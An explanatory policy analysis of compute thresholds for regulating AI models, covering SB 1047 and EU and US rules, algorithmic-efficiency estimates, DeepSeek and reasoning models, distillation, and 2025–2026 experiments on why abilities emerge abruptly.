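The Assembly committee thought that models trained with 10^26 operations might be "completely harmless", and that a model trained with 10^25 might some day be able to cause a critical harm as data and designs improved. This was its reason for letting a state agency revise the threshold.

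A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would produce a false positive by covering Falcon 180B but not Llama 3 8B, which is more capable. A threshold of 10^25 would cover neither model, but it would cover GPT-4, and the committee considered it unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. In 2024 there was no known false positive at 10^26.

The most worrying false negatives come from biology and chemistry. xTrimoPGLM, a model of protein sequences, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. The bill had no lower threshold for biology, so it would not have covered this model even if it was dangerous. Biden's order did have one, at 10^23, which xTrimoPGLM exceeded sixfold. But Hooker saw no sign that xTrimoPGLM and similar models were much riskier than earlier ones, and suggested that the order's threshold might be too low. Training compute does not show whether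 the model is dangerous, so it could be a false negative under the bill or a false positive under the order.

Researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to generate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. It is a clearer example of a dangerous tool that no general threshold would catch. Turning such a design into a weapon would still require materials and laboratory skill, but some evidence already supported Newsom's warning about specialised models when he wrote it.

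Lowering a threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold below the leading models the most cautious choice, but warns that it may burden developers unnecessarily. False positives can also increase under a fixed threshold as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

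How many errors a regulator should accept depends on what each one costs. Let p be the probability that a model above the threshold has a dangerous ability, H the damage it would then cause, r the share of that damage that an examination would prevent, and c the cost of examining the model. Examining it is worthwhile if

p × r × H > c

Let p be the probability that a model would cause harm H without an examination. If H is $500 million, the lowest amount of cyberattack damage that counted as a critical harm under SB 1047, and an examination would prevent half of it, then a $2.5 million examination is worthwhile when p is above 1%. If the duty costs the developer $50 million, for example because it delays a release, p must be above 20%. A crude filter can therefore justify a cheap duty on a model that is probably harmless, but an expensive duty needs better evidence. All of these figures except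 the $500 million are illustrative, and nobody had measured p.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not determine whether a company may proceed with a risky activity. SB 1047 mostly followed this principle, because it banned the release of a model only if the risk was unreasonable, whatever the model's size. But besides testing the model, the developer of a harmless model above the size threshold would still have had to build in a means of complete shutdown before training, pay for yearly audits and accept legal liability, even if the test results were reassuring. The expense would probably have been small next to the training cost of over $100 million, though opponents worried more about the liability.

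### Harm that depends on users and setting

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that whether a model is safe usually depends on who uses it, for what, and with what defences in place. Even a perfect capability test would therefore not satisfy them. Policymakers were looking for the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought they had settled on 10^26 "rather arbitrarily".

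Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, and the harm lies in the web page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model. A model could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are ordinary biology questions, and the hardest steps, such as obtaining materials and growing cells safely, take place in a laboratory. They therefore wanted most defences, such as email filters, to be outside the model.

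They also argued that what matters is a model's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. They judged that open models added little marginal risk in finding software flaws but a substantial one in producing sexual images of people without their consent. Image models tend to need much less training compute than language models, so a compute threshold would miss the second problem. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes this and says that such harms need other rules.

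Cullen O'Keefe, in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), replied that some safety measures belong with the model and others with the system around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allowed a few exceptions, including child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. Developers also cannot undo an open release, which is another reason to examine the model itself.

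The essay's own recommendations also leave room for a size threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted testers to use the most advanced models to give defenders early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do, not to certify that the models were safe. Training compute is one way to choose those models.

The use-based rules Newsom preferred work well when the user is a hospital, a bank or an employer, which a regulator can find and inspect. They do little to stop a criminal from secretly using a general-purpose model to cause the kinds of harm SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A government can regulate both uses and models, as the EU does in the AI Act.

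### Open models and small companies

Developers of open models feared SB 1047 because they cannot control copies that others have downloaded. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the shutdown requirement would stop companies from releasing models openly. The committee narrowed the requirement to models and computers under the developer's own control, so developers would not have had to build a remote off-switch into downloadable models. Fine-tuning was harder to address, because a company that released a covered model openly still had to consider what others might turn it into.

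Small companies worried more about the bill's indirect effects than its direct costs, since none of them was spending $100 million on computing for a single model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the rules would discourage new companies from training large models and so entrench the existing leaders. Start-ups that build on open models would also lose out if large companies stopped releasing those models. The bill included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but building it depended on the legislature later providing the money.

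Testing every model's abilities instead of using the threshold would have placed a far greater burden on start-ups, according to Transformer. Without a first filter, every developer would have to pay for the tests. Other filters, such as a model's number of users or its observed effects, can only be applied after its release.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that developers release 1,000 models a year, that 20 of them exceed the threshold, and that four of the five dangerous ones are among those 20. At $2.5 million per examination, testing the 20 costs $50 million. Testing the other 980 costs $2.45 billion and finds one more dangerous model. If an examination prevents half the damage, this is worthwhile only if that model would have caused at least $4.9 billion of damage. A serious pandemic would cost far more than that, which is a reason to add a second, targeted filter for small biological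 models rather than ignore them or test every model.

Rules based on use would also reach more companies. Only a handful of developers would have had to comply with SB 1047, while a rule for hiring or medical software applies to every firm that sells or uses it. That wider reach may be justified to prevent discrimination or medical errors, but it undermines the claim that dropping compute thresholds would make regulation lighter.

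Another problem, according to *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, is that a threshold gives developers one more reason to find ways to use less compute. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies short of chips already had strong reasons to do so. If they succeed, models below the threshold become more capable and the filter misses more of them. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* acknowledges a related difficulty with OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 that performs better when it does more computation before answering. It suggests that regulators could count that computation too, or extend the rules to any model as capable as those above the threshold, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge".

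## 2025: Reasoning models and cheaper training change what compute measures

OpenAI's o1 was an early sign that a model could become much more capable through work that adds little to a count of training operations. In 2025 and 2026 researchers measured how far the link between training compute and capability had weakened, as Hooker had warned it would. Developers needed less compute to reach a given level of performance. After the main training stage, they also taught models to reason, let them compute for longer before answering, and trained small models on the outputs of large ones. A regulator can account for this first change by lowering a compute threshold, but the others are harder to address because they alter what a count of training compute measures.

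### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves when a fixed level of performance takes less training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, using their loss on standard collections of text. They took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let parameters and data become more valuable each year:

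L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the time in years, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. They left out E, the loss of an ideal predictor, because they could not estimate it from their data. "Effective compute", the amount a developer would have needed with the old methods, grows by a factor of e^(a+b) a year. In their preferred fit, it doubled about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

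If a level of performance takes C₀ operations today, then after m months it takes

C₀ × 2^(−m/8)

Biden signed his executive order in October 2023, 38 months before December 2026. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, performance that took 10^26 FLOP at the signing would need 10^26 × 2^(−4.75), or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, by December 2026, which is below even the European threshold. With a halving time of 14 months the figure is 1.5 × 10^25, and with 5 months it is 5 × 10^23.

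The study stopped at 2023 and covered only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later estimates used other methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 tests, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in a family share the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on k. The three families separately give factors of 4, 5 and 20.

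*The Price of Progress* (2025) used the prices customers pay and found that the price of achieving a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate algorithmic progress, it looked only at open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, is at the high end of the estimates. It tracked the cheapest models to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025, and included gains made after pretraining. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader thought 60 times a year was too high but 3 times a year was too low.

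Two groups trained models themselves instead of analysing published ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual inventions, while Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) compared the public training methods and datasets of successive years. Anson Ho, who led two of the earlier studies, reviewed the field in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. His best guess for the rate of progress was 10 times a year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 50, and he added that the guess might change from day to day.

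The last column of the table applies each rate for 38 months to a level of performance that took 10^26 FLOP at the start.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Compute needed after 38 months |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh, small models only | 1.57 times | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 4 × 10^24 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 3 × 10^24 |
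| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 3 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 7 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 2 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2 × 10^20 |

The figure in the bottom row, about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, is a reason for caution. OpenAI used about that much compute for the smallest version of GPT-3, and it is hard to believe that a model trained with so little could match one trained with 10^26. A rate measured over two years among the models that used the least compute probably does not hold over so many orders of magnitude. Ho applied a similar check to his own guess. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency, but their designs do not look different enough to explain it.

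The estimates based on published models share several weaknesses. Developers often keep their training compute secret, which leaves few data points. Ho's 2024 model treated every company as equally efficient at any given date, and a critic calculated that this could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. Developers also tune models to well-known tests, which makes cheap models look better than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of a factor of 2 to 6 a year, based on the 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the rate inferred from prices is close to the rate for pretraining, which somewhat supports a factor of about 3.

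### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly rate assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against this. Halving the compute needed every eight months between 2012 and 2023 adds up to a 22,000-fold gain. But when they removed well-known improvements from small models, all of them together accounted for only a 7.9-fold gain. These improvements included the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which almost all current language models use.

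They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,400 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the transformer and the better division of compute between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced with Chinchilla.

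If this is right, large developers have gained much more from new algorithms than small developers have. Algorithmic progress at 10^16 FLOP may have been only 20-fold over a decade, less than the improvement in hardware. The measured rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. A series of modern models trained with increasing compute appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly growth in efficiency when compared with ordinary transformers. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP concerns the performance of recent large models, so a rate measured from the networks of 2012 may exaggerate how quickly the threshold goes out of date.

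However, Ho pointed out that the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, but the conclusions extend to 10^23. His own 2025 study had too little data to test whether efficiency improves faster at large scales.

Better data may matter more than better algorithms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Because the datasets were public, small developers could benefit too. But the tests were easy, and Patel and his co-author suspected that careful data selection helps large models less. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach held data and model size fixed and found progress of only about 1.6 times a year.

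*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that lowering the threshold as efficiency improves would no longer help if the compute needed for a dangerous model fell so far that developers could train it on small clusters that nobody monitors.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a prominent example in December 2024 with its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* called V3 the best open pretrained model of its time and estimated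 that it used about a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3.

Much of the public reaction was about cost. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments, so the figure cannot be compared with a rival's whole research budget. It is closer to what a compute threshold measures, because the European guidelines also leave out failed experiments.

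V3's training compute was consistent with existing scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that a model of this kind would need 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 performed surprisingly well for that amount of compute. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* notes that Llama 3 70B took about twice the compute and did significantly worse, and attributes the difference to DeepSeek's better algorithms and possibly better data. Epoch AI still judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. V3 was thus good evidence that reaching a given capability took less compute than before, but not that extra compute had stopped being useful.

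### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of having it predict existing text. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a checker scores them, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running a program. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make answers scoring above the group's average more likely.

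Epoch AI estimated that the core of this training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or a fifth of the compute for V3's pretraining. It assumed 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 problems, 64 answers per problem and about 4,000 tokens per answer, for a total of roughly 2.1 trillion tokens, and eight operations per active parameter per token. The number of problems per step was a guess based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and Epoch AI thought the true total compute could be half as large. DeepSeek later said that training R1 cost $294,000, according to Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek*. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million for the training done on top of V3, so its compute estimate may be too high.

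R1 came close to o1, which did better on six of the 11 tests for which DeepSeek published scores for both models. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still somewhat stronger, because developers tend to publish the comparisons that favour them. Even if a second round of reinforcement learning took as much compute as the first, V3 and R1 together used less than half of 10^25 FLOP. The European presumption of systemic risk would therefore not apply to R1, although the Commission could still designate it.

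*Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* (2025), by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, argues that a threshold based on total FLOP counts every operation equally, even though an operation spent on reasoning training had come to add much more capability than one spent on pretraining. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. OpenAI's o1 later scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Epoch AI believed that OpenAI had built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute, though OpenAI had confirmed neither the base model nor the amount of compute. Part of the improvement came from letting o1 compute for longer before it answered.

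R1-Zero, the first version of R1, is a cleaner case because DeepSeek published the model's starting point. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning.

Reasoning training also changed which of OpenAI's models used the most compute. GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend. Yet GPT-5 was clearly better, scoring 2.65 on the combined scale of Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. That gap equals about a year of progress among leading models.

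Epoch AI attributed the reversal to a difference in returns between pretraining and later training. It estimated that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its rough illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, and the new techniques could match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release something soon.

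Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. Companies could multiply reasoning training quickly while it was a small part of the total, but once it was as large as pretraining, each further increase would cost about as much as increasing the whole budget. It therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The reversal matters for the assumption that the largest model is the most likely to have new abilities, but it makes no legal difference under a threshold that both models exceed.

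### Computation at the time of use

Reasoning models also use more inference compute, the computation a model performs when it answers. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7 × 10^14 operations to write 10,000 tokens. Matching the pretraining compute of V3 would take more than four billion answers of that length. The compute used for one answer is therefore negligible compared with a compute threshold, even if the extra reasoning determines whether the answer is right.

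A regulator cannot solve this by adding inference compute to the total. Training compute is fixed once training ends, but each user can choose how long the model reasons and how many attempts it makes. The developer cannot know before release the most compute any customer will use. Tools cause a similar problem because they can make a model more capable after training. Epoch AI gives the examples of o3, an OpenAI model that did significantly better when it could use tools, and Claude Code, a program that makes Anthropic's general model much better at programming without further training.

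In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the European threshold, Biden's order and Britain's emerging voluntary approach, and found that none imposed duties that depended on inference. He considered compute thresholds useful for first screening but wanted separate controls on how people run models. He examined 20 possible controls and found that companies already had the basic technology for 15. None would be adequate against a capable government running a model on its own computers.

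High inference compute is still expensive, which limits who can use it. The gap is therefore less serious for casual misuse than for use by companies and states with large budgets.

### Distillation and uncounted computation

In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta used a much larger model, Behemoth, to help train its smaller Llama 4 models, and DeepSeek used one of its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning. Counting only the student's training compute, as the European guidelines do, leaves out most of the computation behind its abilities.

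The rules also count other kinds of computation unevenly. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text written by GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. The EU counts the compute used to generate such synthetic data, but Biden's order did not. Neither counts the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doubted that counting more kinds of computation would be enough, because researchers do not know how much each kind adds to capability or how the kinds interact.

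Distillation requires a strong teacher model, so it spreads existing abilities to cheaper models more than it creates new ones. If the teacher exceeds the compute threshold, a regulator has a chance to examine an ability in the teacher first. This helps only if the regulator acts before student models with the same ability become common.

### Compute as a cost

The policy writer Dean Ball anticipated part of this in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in spring 2024. He compared compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, an American law that puts stricter rules on banks with more capital. Such size tests also distort behaviour, but companies generally want to grow, so successful banks tend to end up under the stricter rules. AI developers, however, want to use less compute even without a law, because it is a cost. Ball gave the example of Cohere, which had released a model about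 a year after the original GPT-4 that outperformed it with roughly an eighteenth of its parameters.

His argument is strongest for a fixed level of capability, where the efficiency estimates support it, and weaker for a company's total use of compute. Developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to build better models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. A company that wants the best model on the market has a reason to use both better methods and more compute, although its next model is not always larger, as GPT-5 shows.

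Ball saw two unattractive choices for lawmakers. If they kept raising the threshold to match the largest models, it would cover only a few big companies, while smaller companies would soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they left it unchanged, they would eventually regulate much of the industry. He favored keeping reporting duties for the largest training runs but no longer using compute to decide which models to regulate.

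### Fixed and relative thresholds

Growing budgets push more models above a fixed threshold, even as efficiency lets capable models fall below it. To forecast how many models will exceed the threshold, Kumar and Manning projected that the world's AI computing would grow about fourfold a year, then divided it among models of different sizes as in the past. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

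| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a tenth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The same method, applied to 2020–2023, produced intervals that contained the actual numbers. But the forecast counts models wherever developers release them, including any sold only in China, to which European law does not apply. It also predates GPT-5 and assumes that companies will keep putting most of their training compute into models near the largest size.

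The last column describes a relative threshold. For example, a regulator could apply extra duties to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model trained by the start of that quarter. Heim and Koessler had suggested something similar. Unlike Hooker's proposal to rank models on several measures each year, this would let developers know before training whether the duties would apply. It would also give the regulator a steady workload of about 15 models a year.

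A relative threshold has the drawback of rising with the industry's largest training runs, whether or not larger models are safe. If those runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, the threshold rises fivefold in FLOP each year, and the effective compute of a model just below it rises fifteenfold. Under a fixed threshold, the effective compute just below the line rises threefold. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to a third of its previous level each year.

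This also complicates the claim that a fixed threshold gradually covers more harmless models. At the rate of algorithmic progress Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would match one trained with about 2.7 × 10^26 in October 2023. The 2026 model may be ordinary for its time and still be as capable as a model large enough to fall under Biden's order when he signed it. Kumar and Manning say that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its distance from the largest model.

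A relative threshold also depends on the largest training run, which may not produce the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, although the largest runs were growing much faster. Meta's Behemoth was one of the larger runs, but it did not clearly beat the best models from other companies. A very large but mediocre model could therefore raise the threshold for everyone else.

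### Compute spending and the leading models of 2026

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all this and argue that the most capable models still come from the developers with the most compute. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors expected this to continue. They thought compute could still help identify models for scrutiny, even if it could not predict exactly what the models would do.

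Data from 2026 support the claim about developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published in April, reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic held the top places on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

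These figures describe companies, while a compute threshold applies to individual models. A company's spending also pays for experiments and for answering customers, and a company with a popular model can afford more compute, so success may lead to spending as well as result from it. The same test is hard to run on individual models because developers seldom publish their training compute, with exceptions such as a disclosure by Anthropic in 2026. When Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the more capable one had used less compute. Capability rankings also depend on the task, since Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In 2026, compute was therefore a good guide to which developers to examine, but a less reliable guide to which of their models were most capable.

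## 2025–2026: New experiments on why abilities appear abruptly

Most of the early evidence for emergent abilities came from one model of each size, so nobody could tell whether a larger model had gained an ability because of its size or by luck. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this by training small models many times. Others examined the inside of a network as an ability appeared. Meanwhile, evaluators recorded how quickly dangerous abilities grew in the leading models, which is the evidence most relevant to regulators' concerns.

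### Training the same model many times

Every training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of various sizes, using 200 different seeds for each size. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, the researchers had them write each answer backwards and gave them markers for the position of each digit. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that scored close to zero.

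Two groups of training runs can produce a jump. Suppose, for example, that each run either fails and scores 0% or succeeds and scores 80%, and that larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 80% |
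| 6 (largest) | 95% | 76% | 80% |

The average rises steadily, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 80% between the third and fourth sizes. Successful runs score no higher at the largest size than at the smallest, so the whole improvement comes from a larger share of runs succeeding. If someone trained only the second and fifth sizes, even the average would seem to jump, from 20% to 64%.

A developer who trained one model of each size would see a single clean jump about half the time, and the size at which it appeared would depend on chance. In almost all the other cases, a larger model would fail at a task that a smaller one could do.

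The real experiments followed this pattern closely. On addition, the most common score rose abruptly with model size, while the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that as models grew, scores jumped for one seed and rose in nearly a straight line for another. Using the same seed at every size does not remove the effect of chance, because the seed produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes.

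The networks also needed a minimum size to succeed. Highly successful runs on addition appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. On the counting task, one-layer networks never managed sequences longer than those in training, at any width the researchers tried. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained only one model of each size would probably have overestimated it.

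Zhao and colleagues also checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups. They rescored the addition models using a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, and the two groups remained.

The counting task results may explain some cases of inverse scaling. As the networks became wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered. Accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout, so average accuracy dipped because the share of runs that succeeded temporarily fell.

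A grammar experiment shows that the outcome of training can also be less predictable for a larger model. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong one, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. In one set of 80 runs, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

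Training large language models hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing models and trained them further. They used the versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained the models on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They did this 80 times for the smaller version, with different random numbers each time.

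When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they did not give valid multiple-choice answers. At 10%, they split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around that level or higher. The larger models did so consistently at only 10%. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, but the overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster. This fits the older observation that loss is predictable even when particular abilities are not.

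The Qwen experiment is only indirect evidence about how large models gain abilities. The models had learned the material before the researchers damaged them, and much of what they regained was the tendency to answer in the right format. Nobody has trained a leading model with hundreds of different random seeds, so the size of the effect at 10^25 FLOP is unknown.

### Attention patterns and sudden learning

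Repeated training runs show that luck affects whether a network learns an ability, but they don't show what changes inside the network when it does. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines those changes in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

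The four tasks were simple: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was the recipient. A model counted as having the ability if it gave the correct next token the highest probability. On the copying task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The timing varied from seed to seed, but larger models succeeded earlier on average.

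Within a single training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000-step run, the copies were 1,000 steps apart. Because probability is a continuous measure, the scoring rule cannot explain this jump either.

In the copying task, the ability appeared suddenly, just as two kinds of attention head took shape. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which sets how much weight every token gives to the tokens before it. A head that has learned nothing useful often spreads this weight fairly evenly. To copy a string, the model needs one kind of head to focus on the previous token and the other to focus on the matching place in the original. These patterns are "sparse", meaning that nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens.

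To find out whether the attention patterns caused the ability, Baherwani and colleagues inserted them into the model early:

1. They took the first saved copy that could do the task and the copy just before it, which could not.
2. They gave both the same prompt and recorded the attention pattern of each head in the later copy.
3. They ran the earlier copy again with one head's pattern replaced by the later version, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.
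4. They repeated this for every head, chose the 16 with the largest effect, and replaced those patterns together.

The earlier copy then recovered most of the missing performance without any change to its parameters. Replacing more heads had a stronger effect, so the ability depended on several heads working together. The rest of the network could already use the right information, but the earlier copy's heads were not yet finding it.

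The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to test them, which made success more likely. They also found that a single model learned to handle different copying prompts at different times, so an average score across many prompts would tend to rise more gradually than the score on any one. In the largest models, they checked whether the same heads were important for several copying prompts. The important heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random.

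Baherwani and colleagues then used artificial tasks to study why such patterns are hard to learn. In one, the network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. Identifying only two of the three bits doesn't help, because the third can reverse the answer. The network's overall loss stayed flat for long periods and fell in steps. In one step the researchers examined closely, two attention heads had together picked out the right inputs for one output bit. When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

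Longer sequences made the search harder. On a second task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells in a row, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the same kind of help they started to improve after about 100. This suggests how sudden abilities and smooth scaling laws can coexist. If a model learns thousands of small things at different times, it can learn each one abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly.

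More attention heads made the patterns easier to find, perhaps because each head searches separately. But extra layers made the 16-bit task harder, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed at it while a one-layer network succeeded. MLP-Mixer, another type of network, learned this task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the second task. In a small trial with four seeds, brief training on artificial data made some language abilities appear sooner. A developer could therefore make an ability appear sooner by changing the design or the data, with little or no extra training compute.

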